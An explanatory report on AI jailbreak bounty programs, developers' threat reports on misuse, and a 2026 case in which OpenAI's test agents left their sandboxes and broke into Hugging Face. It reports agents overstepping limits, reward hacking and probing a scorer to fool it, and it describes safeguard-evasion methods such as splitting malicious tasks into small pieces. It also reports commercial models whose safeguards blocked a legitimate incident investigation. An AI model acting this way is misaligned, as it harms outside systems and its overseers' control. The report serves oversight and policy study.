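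OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (September 2025) had the same prizes and number of questions, but a successful prompt also had to avoid "prompting moderation". OpenAI did not define the phrase, but it presumably meant that the attack must not trigger the company's separate monitoring. If so, researchers had to defeat all the safeguards, not just the model's training.

The next known round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), had only five questions, all on biology, and covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex. OpenAI no longer offered a fixed prize for using several prompts. In July 2026, it turned this round into a continuing private program and doubled the main reward (OpenAI, 2026).

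| Applications opened or program announced | Model | Questions | Reward for one prompt that clears them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 17, 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| August 25, 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5, in Codex Desktop | 5 | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July |
| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | A "predefined biosafety challenge" | $50,000 |

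The two companies now run similar programs. Both accept applications continuously, focus on biology, choose their participants and require a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's top reward is $15,000 higher than Anthropic's.

### How the rules deal with duplicates, reproduction and severity

Google declined to pay for jailbreaks partly because it could not easily tell whether two of them were the same. Anthropic and OpenAI reduce this problem by requiring a universal jailbreak, one that works on a whole list of questions, because very few methods can do this. In 2025, OpenAI also offered its main prize only to the first person to succeed, so its staff did not have to decide whether two winning prompts exploited the same weakness. However, a researcher who came second with a different method had no guarantee of payment.

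Anthropic pays for each "novel" universal jailbreak, so its staff still have to compare techniques. Its terms do not define novelty. In its separate security bounty, Anthropic pays one reward for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. That rule is harder to apply to jailbreaks because their causes are often unclear.

The bounties also avoid much of Google's difficulty in reproducing reports, because an engineer can put the same questions to the same system. OpenAI names the model and requires a clean chat, and Anthropic gives participants access to a copy of the model and classifiers that it is currently running.

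Chance still affects the result. If each attempt is independent, a technique that gets a full answer to any one question 90% of the time would clear ten questions in a single pass only 35% of the time (0.9^10), but five questions 59% of the time (0.9^5). If it worked 80% of the time, the figures would be 11% and 33%. OpenAI's change from ten questions to five therefore made the test considerably easier for an unreliable technique, assuming the new questions were no harder.

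As with its 50% rule for agent hijacks, OpenAI does not specify in its announcements how many attempts a researcher may make. A real attacker can retry, so a technique that works 80% of the time is nearly as dangerous as one that always works, unless OpenAI notices the repeated attempts and closes the account.

The companies deal with much of the problem of severity by choosing questions with dangerous answers. They then need to judge how good the model's answers are. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on a later version of Anthropic's safeguard, describes how graders used a rubric to compare each answer with what a model without safeguards would give. An answer with at least 75% of that detail was a "strong pass". Anthropic multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each additional strong pass, so seven additional passes would raise it by about 41% if the increases compounded. It also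 raised rewards for universal attacks and cut them for attacks that got fewer questions answered, which is the opposite of what Willison wanted.

The comparison measures how much harmful detail the classifiers let through, but not how much that detail would help someone make a weapon, because a model without safeguards might give an answer that is wrong or already in a textbook. Anthropic's March 2026 terms partly address this by having graders consider accuracy as well as detail. Anthropic still decides at its sole discretion whether a jailbreak has revealed a substantial amount of harmful information, so a researcher can get an answer to every question and still disagree with the company about the reward.

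A fixed list also becomes less useful over time. A developer could block the topics on the list but leave related ones exposed, and researchers could design a technique that works only on the listed questions. Anthropic replaced four of its eight questions during later testing, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The company gave participants the old questions and their rubrics to help them improve their submissions.

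### Anthropic's other reporting channels

Anthropic runs the jailbreak bounty separately from its program for technical flaws, although it uses the word "vulnerability" for both. Its May 2025 announcement defined a universal jailbreak as a vulnerability that consistently bypasses Claude's safety measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers "technical vulnerabilities" in its websites, applications and other internet-facing systems, such as misconfigurations and SQL injection. It excludes adversarial testing of models and content issues in prompts and responses.

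The company's security bounty makes the same division. In its rules of May 7, 2026, Anthropic limits the program to infrastructure and code and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. It asks people to email these problems to the team that handles model safety reports, with enough detail to reproduce them. The fraudulent bank messages and the wrong dose would both go to that address, and Anthropic does not mention payment for these reports.

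The leaked mail is harder to classify, because Anthropic does not mention prompt injection in its disclosure policy or its security bounty rules. Anthropic might treat the leak as a security flaw, or as one of the "issues related to model content and responses" that it excludes from the security bounty. A researcher would have to ask which applies.

People outside the jailbreak bounty can report universal jailbreaks on biological topics through a public form. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) lists the form beside the route for security flaws and mentions no reward. Anthropic began accepting such reports in May 2025, including reports of techniques people had found on social media. Through the form, Anthropic can learn about a technique from someone who does not want to apply to the bounty or sign an agreement.

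The choice of channel also affects how Anthropic treats the researcher. Under its security policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, credit the researcher in any public disclosure if they agree, and not take legal action over research that follows the policy. The policy excludes model testing, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave's concern about safe harbor applies to anyone who tries to jailbreak Claude on an ordinary account. Participants in the jailbreak bounty are in a better position because Anthropic gives them model access specifically for "authorized red-teaming".

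### Cyber jailbreaks and the Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic included cybersecurity in its August 2024 bounty, but its main program now covers only biology. Anthropic opened a separate channel for cyber jailbreaks after a June 2026 dispute over how serious one was.

The dispute concerned Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9 with classifiers intended to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Amazon researchers bypassed them and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version for selected partners with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government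 lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because several less capable models, including competitors' models, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also said the work was routine and defensive, and that its classifiers had blocked such work only as a precaution. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but an outside expert, Luta Security founder Katie Moussouris, also thought the restrictions were hard to justify. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘Fix this code’* that she found the jailbreak easy but argued that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

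Anthropic then quickly trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. A bounty for jailbreaks does not measure how often a fix blocks harmless requests.

The dispute showed that neither companies nor governments had an agreed way to judge a jailbreak's severity. The shared scale that Anthropic proposed in response runs from 0 to 4 and applies to cyber jailbreaks. In its early draft, Anthropic combines scores for four criteria:

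- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different offensive tasks it works on;
- how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide, scoring stops and the overall level is 0. This resembles Google's exclusion of harms "already possible with other tools", but Anthropic makes clear that the comparison depends on the date. Its example is Log4Shell, a well-known software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else would have been serious, but it would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

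Anthropic scores a technique 0 for ease of access if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gives it the full score if it is already public. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity even though the model has not changed. This makes sense if attackers are likely to learn the method only through publication, but an easy jailbreak that is confidential could receive too low a score, because someone else could find it independently.

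Researchers can submit suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne. Anthropic mentions no reward in either of its posts about the program. The fraudulent bank messages would fall outside this program too, because Anthropic's cyber classifiers cover fraud and scams only when they involve malware or some other cyber element.

### Whether researchers may publish

Researchers who join the biological bounties give up much of their freedom to publish. Anthropic allows participants to reveal that the program exists and that they take part. They need its express permission to disclose any jailbreak, even a resolved one, or the questions, classifier details, model information or names of other participants. OpenAI's confidentiality agreements for the 2025 rounds and for GPT-5.5 covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and its continuing program also requires a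 confidentiality agreement.

Anthropic may use, share or publish the data participants submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them. It could therefore describe a researcher's technique in a paper while the researcher still needs permission to describe it.

The restrictions are much looser for technical flaws. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to disclose vulnerabilities publicly and asks only to coordinate the timing, although researchers must wait for its written confirmation before publishing. They can expect to publish a flaw such as a faulty login page eventually, but may never be able to publish a universal jailbreak found through the bounty.

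The main argument for keeping jailbreaks secret is that anyone who reads a working method can reuse it. Unlike users of flawed software, potential victims of a biological weapon can't use the details of a jailbreak to protect themselves, so publishing them mostly helps attackers and other developers.

This argument can apply even after a fix, because a variation on the technique may get past the updated classifier, and the original may still work on another company's model. Anthropic also has reason to keep its test questions confidential. A published list would show attackers which topics it considers most dangerous and let future participants prepare.

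However, secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the companies' claims. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing its own offline tests and a program of internal and external testing. Any bounty participants who contributed to that program could not publish their findings to support or dispute the claim.

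Researchers' public claims can be unreliable too. SecurityWeek reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had rejected a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that another model had produced some of the examples and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic may well have been right, but readers had to choose between its account and the researcher's. An independent grader with access to the questions and rubrics could have settled the dispute without publishing the jailbreak method.

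Other developers also lose a chance to fix their models. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic encourages people who find a vulnerability affecting several AI services to report it to each company. But under the bounty agreement, participants need Anthropic's consent to tell anyone outside the program about a jailbreak. If the same technique works on a competitor's model, they may be unable to warn that competitor, even privately. The dangers of publication do not justify this restriction, because a private warning would not make the method public.

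Anthropic and OpenAI set no date in their terms after which participants may publish, so they don't face the pressure an ordinary embargo creates to finish a repair before a deadline. The restrictions may also discourage academics, whose careers depend on publishing, which would leave the companies with fewer skilled people testing their safeguards.

Anthropic sets a deadline for publishing the flaws it reports in other organizations' software. From January 1, 2027, that deadline will drop from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic says models are making it more likely that someone else will find the same bug, so it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months.

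If other people are increasingly likely to find the same jailbreak, permanent secrecy protects the public less than it seems to. Anthropic could let participants privately inform other developers and government testers if a jailbreak is still unresolved after a month. Publishing jailbreaks after 30 days would be harder to justify than publishing software flaws, because people who run the affected software can protect themselves once a flaw is published, and Anthropic allows extra time for flaws that are hard to repair.

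The companies could also publish more about the results without revealing any technique. HackerOne's account of the February 2025 challenge gives the number of participants, chats and winning teams, and how many of those teams used a universal jailbreak. Similar figures for the private bounties, along with the time each repair took, would let outsiders see whether universal jailbreaks are becoming harder to find.

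## What developers publish about misuse by their users

Developers use bounties to learn how someone might misuse a model, and they monitor their own users to learn who is misusing it. Several publish their findings in threat reports. OpenAI began its series in February 2024. Someone who used the email assistant to send fraudulent bank messages could appear in such a report, although a researcher who showed OpenAI, Google or Microsoft the same trick would probably not earn a bounty.

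### How usage policies define misuse

A developer's usage policy defines misuse of its products. The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) that takes effect on November 12, 2026 applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who reach Claude through another company's app. It contains prohibitions for everyone, extra requirements for high-risk uses, and guidelines for certain products, such as consumer chatbots. These rules are for users, so they don't cover harm that a developer's own agents do without a user's direction.

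A user can break the policy without meaning harm. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, Anthropic requires users to have a qualified human oversee decisions that affect people's health, and to tell those people that AI is involved. A clinic that let Claude set doses without this oversight would break the policy even if the doses were right.

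The definition of misuse also changes from year to year. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic said it had combined its rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites into one section after finding state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run them. It had already prohibited this activity under four separate headings. Business Today reported that Anthropic also dropped its blanket ban on personalized voter targeting, so honest campaign messages tailored to particular voters stop being misuse on November 12. Another new rule forbids sustained, needless cruelty toward the models themselves, which Anthropic calls "abusive behavior", a sense unrelated to spam or fraud.

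Anthropic also bars people in certain countries from using Claude, and some cases in its threat reports involve users banned for breaking that rule. Two of its five published biology cases concern researchers who worked on venoms and toxins, mostly with stated therapeutic aims. Anthropic banned them for evading its regional restrictions and does not claim they intended harm. It therefore helps to check which rule a user broke before counting a published case as deliberate misuse.

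### How companies find and ban accounts

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how staff detect and investigate suspicious activity, identify the people behind it where the evidence allows, and ban their accounts. Staff then share the findings where relevant and use them to improve the company's safeguards. Their leads come from automated tools, the policy enforcement team, outside partners and public sources.

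Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, describes cases that Anthropic detected in different ways. In one case, a classifier blocked a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous, and investigators traced it to a platform serving dozens of life scientists. In another, a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian-speaking operator who was producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

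A single conversation often shows little sign of misuse. A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, but Claude played most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single chat showed how the studio made its money or that it was deceiving its customers. An engineer who reproduced one of these chats would probably have found no bug to fix. Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts, as anti-abuse teams do with spam.

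The investigations also reveal ways around safeguards that bounties would not pay for. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. This method is not a universal jailbreak, but it helped the developer build working spyware.

Bans often cause only a short interruption. The operator of the biology platform regained access within days. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool. Another ban came too late to stop a phone surveillance platform that a consultant had built with Claude for Mali's intelligence service, because the platform runs a local model on local computers.

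### The 2026 threat reports compared

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published threat reports in 2026, but they draw on different evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on May 11, combines findings from Gemini with the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, which investigates break-ins at other organizations. It can therefore cover attackers who used models other than Google's. Its most prominent finding was an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and Google believes the attacker used AI to develop the exploit. This finding is evidence of how attackers use AI, but not necessarily of misuse by Google's users.

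| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2026 reports** | February, June, August and October | September | February and May |
| **Kinds of misuse** | Mainly scams and covert influence operations | Cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation | Mainly cyberattacks, with distillation in February |
| **Main evidence** | Activity on ChatGPT, compared with public material | Activity on Claude, public sources and data from partners | Activity on Gemini, Mandiant's investigations and Google's own research |

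Anthropic says it publishes the "most notable and novel" misuse it has found, rather than typical cases. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes early signs of new methods and attackers' proofs of concept. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) presents the company's work partly as a defense of democratic institutions against foreign manipulation, and includes a Chinese influence campaign against American data centers. OpenAI also covers ordinary crime. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), includes several scams, and in August the company reported on romance and investment fraud run from Poipet in Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

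Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and developers object when rivals do it covertly. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. Anthropic is the most direct victim, but it argues that the public is also at risk because a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

Anthropic rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories and measures how far content spreads beyond where it started. OpenAI appears to use the same scale. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, but Anthropic put the operation in Category Two because the content attracted few real readers.

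OpenAI gave its first Category Five rating in October 2026 to a Russian operation, although the operation used ChatGPT mostly for writing internal reports. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into organizing activities that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. After a Polish news report about one event, a member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

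The rating depends partly on claims by the operators, who had reason to exaggerate. OpenAI disclosed that they had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. The company could not corroborate everything they claimed, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The school event is better supported, because a Peruvian news outlet had reported it.

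Anthropic tries to estimate "uplift" in cyberattacks, or how much more harm an attacker did with AI than they would have done without it, by considering speed, scale and depth. In one break-in, criminals thought to belong to the ShinyHunters extortion group copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens belonging to over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic can measure the 34 hours but has to guess how long the same people would have needed without AI.

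According to Anthropic, none of the cyber operations relied on an entirely new technique. The cost of labor did change, and Google's bounty exclusion for harms "already possible with other tools" does not account for that.

OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. That figure covers only the networks OpenAI chose to report, and a network may have a handful of accounts or hundreds. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved in its October 2026 cases.

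Anthropic gave a more useful figure in a separate study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that 67.3% of them, or about 560 accounts, used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic does not make clear whether the 832 were all the accounts it banned for cyber misuse or a selection.

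Anthropic publishes technical indicators for many of its cases, including internet addresses, domain names and the names of malicious programs. Network administrators can search old traffic records for these and block them in future. Anthropic also gave Apple and Google further details about the dating apps privately, and told other AI developers how the studio had used their models. OpenAI's October report named the Russian operation's fake think tank, the Social Research Center, so editors and academics can check whether they have published or cited its work.

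### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Claims about how much of an attack the AI carried out by itself are the hardest of these to check. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign it called GTG-1002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for an actor it has observed abusing AI. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, Anthropic found that Claude Code carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps. The attack covered 13 of the tactics into which security teams classify intruders' actions, from reconnaissance to data theft.

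The 90% figure measures how work was divided between the agent and people, and it depends on what counts as a step. If an agent scans 900 machines and a person makes 100 decisions about which organizations to attack and what to steal, the agent has done 90% of the steps but perhaps none of the important ones. Anthropic made a similar point in its September 2026 report, writing that people still chose the targets and reviewed the results in the operations it had studied, and that a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

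AI CERTs noted that some researchers urged caution about GTG-1002 because there was little independent validation. Victims or security companies could confirm from their own records whether the attacks happened, but the best evidence of how much of the work Claude did is the record of its sessions, which Anthropic holds. Even a victim with perfect logs would see only commands arriving at its servers, and might infer from their speed that a machine had sent them.

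In September 2026, Anthropic described another espionage case, in which a Russian group, GTG-20006, targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, where it tried to install spyware on their phones and computers. Microsoft had already published a report on the same method in July, under the name CaptiveCrunch, and its separate evidence supports Anthropic's account of the hotel attacks. The claim that AI agents automatically rebuilt the group's malware whenever a security product detected it rests much more heavily on Anthropic's own records.

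Anthropic has since said that the method it documented in November 2025 has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. It pointed out that anyone can download programs such as PentAGI, which reproduce much of the same setup. The availability of these programs makes the original account more plausible, because other people can test whether they work, but it does not verify the 90% figure. Most of the evidence for the spread also comes from Anthropic. The company could answer the doubts by letting an outside investigator examine a sample of the GTG-1002 sessions under a confidentiality agreement and publish their own count of the steps.

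### Warning others without instructing imitators

Attackers as well as defenders can learn from a threat report, but some details are much less risky to publish than others. A malicious domain name helps an administrator block an attack and is nearly useless to an imitator. A description of how someone divided an attack among several AI agents is useful to both. The safest details also go out of date fastest. GTG-20006 could rebuild a program soon after a security product recognized it, so a published file signature might protect people only briefly. Defenders then have to look for patterns of behavior, which are also the details most useful to imitators.

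Anthropic is most cautious about biology. It named some of the viruses but withheld the research techniques and the names of institutions and countries, partly because the people involved are working scientists whom publicity could endanger. As a result, other biologists cannot judge whether Anthropic was right to find the research worrying. This is a serious loss in a field where the same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon.

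Anthropic was more open about distillation. It described how Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had recovered Claude's hidden reasoning by carrying a reference to it from one session into another, and said it was still introducing new defenses. Anthropic may have judged that publishing the method would do little harm because rival developers already knew it. Participants in its jailbreak bounty are not free to decide for themselves whether their own findings are harmless enough to publish.

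Attackers can also use bug reports. One ShinyHunters affiliate appeared to collect bounty submissions from HackerOne for clues about its targets. The same attacker claimed to have earned legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that it had also broken into and extorted.

### Why published cases cannot show how common misuse is

A case appears in a threat report only if the developer detected it and then chose to publish it. Both steps make the published cases less representative of all misuse. Suppose 1,000 careless and 1,000 careful groups misuse a model, and the developer catches 80% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones. It catches 900 groups, and 800 of them (89%) are careless, although the two kinds are equally common. If the developer then publishes only the ten most sophisticated cases, readers may conclude that nearly all attackers are experts.

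OpenAI's Russian case suggests that developers' reports overrepresent groups that rely heavily on AI. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the operators had used AI to save themselves work and that this "helped get them caught". A group that wrote its own memos would have left less evidence for OpenAI to find.

Some misuse is especially hard for a developer to see. The biology platform sent requests through a service with zero data retention, which means nobody stores the content. Other attackers use stolen customer credentials, so their activity appears to belong to the customer. People who run a model on their own computers have no account for a developer to monitor.

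For these reasons, the absence of cases is also weak evidence. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models and noted that they have stronger safeguards. The safeguards may well explain this, but attackers also had much less opportunity to misuse these models than the older ones. The public had had access to Fable 5 for about two months at most when Anthropic stopped collecting cases in August, and never had access to Mythos.

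Press coverage tends to omit these qualifications. CyberScoop opened its article on the report by claiming that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. Anthropic does have striking examples, such as a lone French-speaking activist who got into the internal systems of at least 14 organizations, but a handful of cases chosen for their novelty can show only that this is possible, not that it is usual. By contrast, Piao and colleagues found that most publicly recorded AI incidents concern content safety, a minor theme in the threat reports.

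Outside researchers would need different data to estimate how common misuse is or whether it is growing. The most useful would be monthly counts of bans for each kind of misuse, the number of active accounts, how the company found each case, and how many investigations it left unpublished. Researchers would also need to know when detection methods changed, because bans can rise when misuse increases or when monitoring improves. They would need to interpret account counts carefully too, because a single campaign can use thousands of accounts. Anthropic linked more than 3,500 to Alibaba's campaign.

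The companies already have some of this information in a usable form. Anthropic wrote a summary of the activity on each of the 832 accounts in its cyber study. It could remove identifying details and let approved researchers classify the summaries, which would test its conclusions without giving attackers instructions. For biology, it has released limited information about the activity beyond its published cases. A 30-day search of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

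## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, and the legal definitions of an incident

The cases in the developers' threat reports involve people who misused a product. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to and no outside user was involved. This was a serious security incident for Hugging Face, but its cause was a safety failure at OpenAI.

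Outside researchers could hardly have found this failure through OpenAI's safety bounty program, which accepts reports of material harm by the company's agents only in active products. The model behind most of the breach was a research prototype that outsiders could not use. People outside OpenAI therefore depended on the two companies' disclosures to learn about the breach. California, New York and the European Union require AI developers to report some incidents, but the breach does not clearly match the definition of an incident in any of their laws.

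### The breach and its disclosure

In its technical report of August 26, 2026, OpenAI said the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability, and had placed the agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet.

The agents got out on July 8. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and used them to get into the company's systems. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, collected more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on the research prototype, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells.

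| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | After a security alert, OpenAI staff trace suspicious activity to ExploitGym but let the test continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service; tests resume on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
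| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects them to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's timeline, dates the start of the attack to July 9, when agents first took over an application on another company's cloud service. They later used it against Hugging Face, so the two companies may have counted from different events.

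OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, but eight days after the attack ended. It had first contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

### Three accounts of the same attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an unknown attacker's intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company did not know whether the attacker had jailbroken a commercial model or was running an unrestricted one. It reported the attack to law enforcement and warned users to replace their access tokens.

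Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. The safeguards slowed the investigation, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running without such safeguards.

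Hugging Face softened its account after learning that OpenAI's models were behind the breach. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's later technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune reported. According to that technical report, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the customer content accessed consisted of five datasets, all apparently connected to cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face also toned down its claim that the agents were looking for answer keys, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

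OpenAI called the agents' behavior misaligned and attributed it largely to reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in an unintended way. It believed the agents were looking for solutions online. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22%), and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI's report described a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, called the breach a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

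OpenAI also let in three outside investigators: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

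Wijk and colleagues disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' main aim. They concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. Many agents had already worked out the secret code, or "flag", that they had to submit to pass, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained it by the intended method. The scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

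This disagreement affects how to classify the breach. Searching for answers is cheating on a test, but studying a checking system in order to fool it is closer to deceiving the developer, which one part of California's law covers.

The reasoning some agents wrote before acting shows that the attack was not simply a misunderstanding. In one example published by OpenAI, an agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then continued because it might lead to a solution. Such text is imperfect evidence of why a model acts as it does, but it weakens the argument that the models had no information about the limits of their task.

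Schneier asked why the US government was not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compared the breach to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the internet in 1988. The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris deliberately released a program that entered other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's staff had tried to confine their agents. A prosecutor would probably have to show that a person intended the unauthorized access, and it is unclear whether any intentions the agents had would count.

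### What the investigators could not examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 full transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by its own estimate. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also said that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

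The larger gap concerns OpenAI's own conduct. The investigators did not assess how OpenAI had responded, and the agreed dates, June 26 to July 13, left out the signs from May. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it" remained an open question. OpenAI's technical report answers part of this question, but no independent investigator has published a check of that answer.

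### Why earlier warnings did not stop the tests

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, and suggests that the division between safety and security contributed. In late May, one team saw agents using the internet and passing messages on a message board. The leaders who handled the July 5 security incident either did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered.

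Those leaders treated the events of July 5 as a security problem, and by that standard they acted quickly. They took the damaged service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and, on July 6, reported a vulnerability to JFrog, the company that makes the software, in an ordinary coordinated disclosure. Unlike the software flaw, the agents' habit of attacking whatever stood in their way had no category, no responsible team and no outside company to notify. OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

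OpenAI acknowledged that such behavior does not always "fit neatly" into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. The company is adding a procedure for misalignment to its plan for AI safety incidents. The procedure will define which behaviors staff must escalate, including attempts to get around restrictions, unauthorized coordination between agents and attacks on other companies' security controls. It will also specify who can halt a test and who must join the response.

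Under its new rules, OpenAI wants its monitoring system to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company claims that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this attack, so the claim is weak evidence that the monitoring would detect a different one.

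These rules mostly govern reporting within OpenAI. The procedure includes notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but OpenAI announced no deadline for telling a victim, a regulator or the public. OpenAI has separately asked California to strengthen the state's reporting law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Slower disclosures

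Other breaches took much longer to become public. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations' systems during badly configured tests. The earliest case happened in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Meta also disclosed unauthorized access by its agents. According to Mission Local, Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

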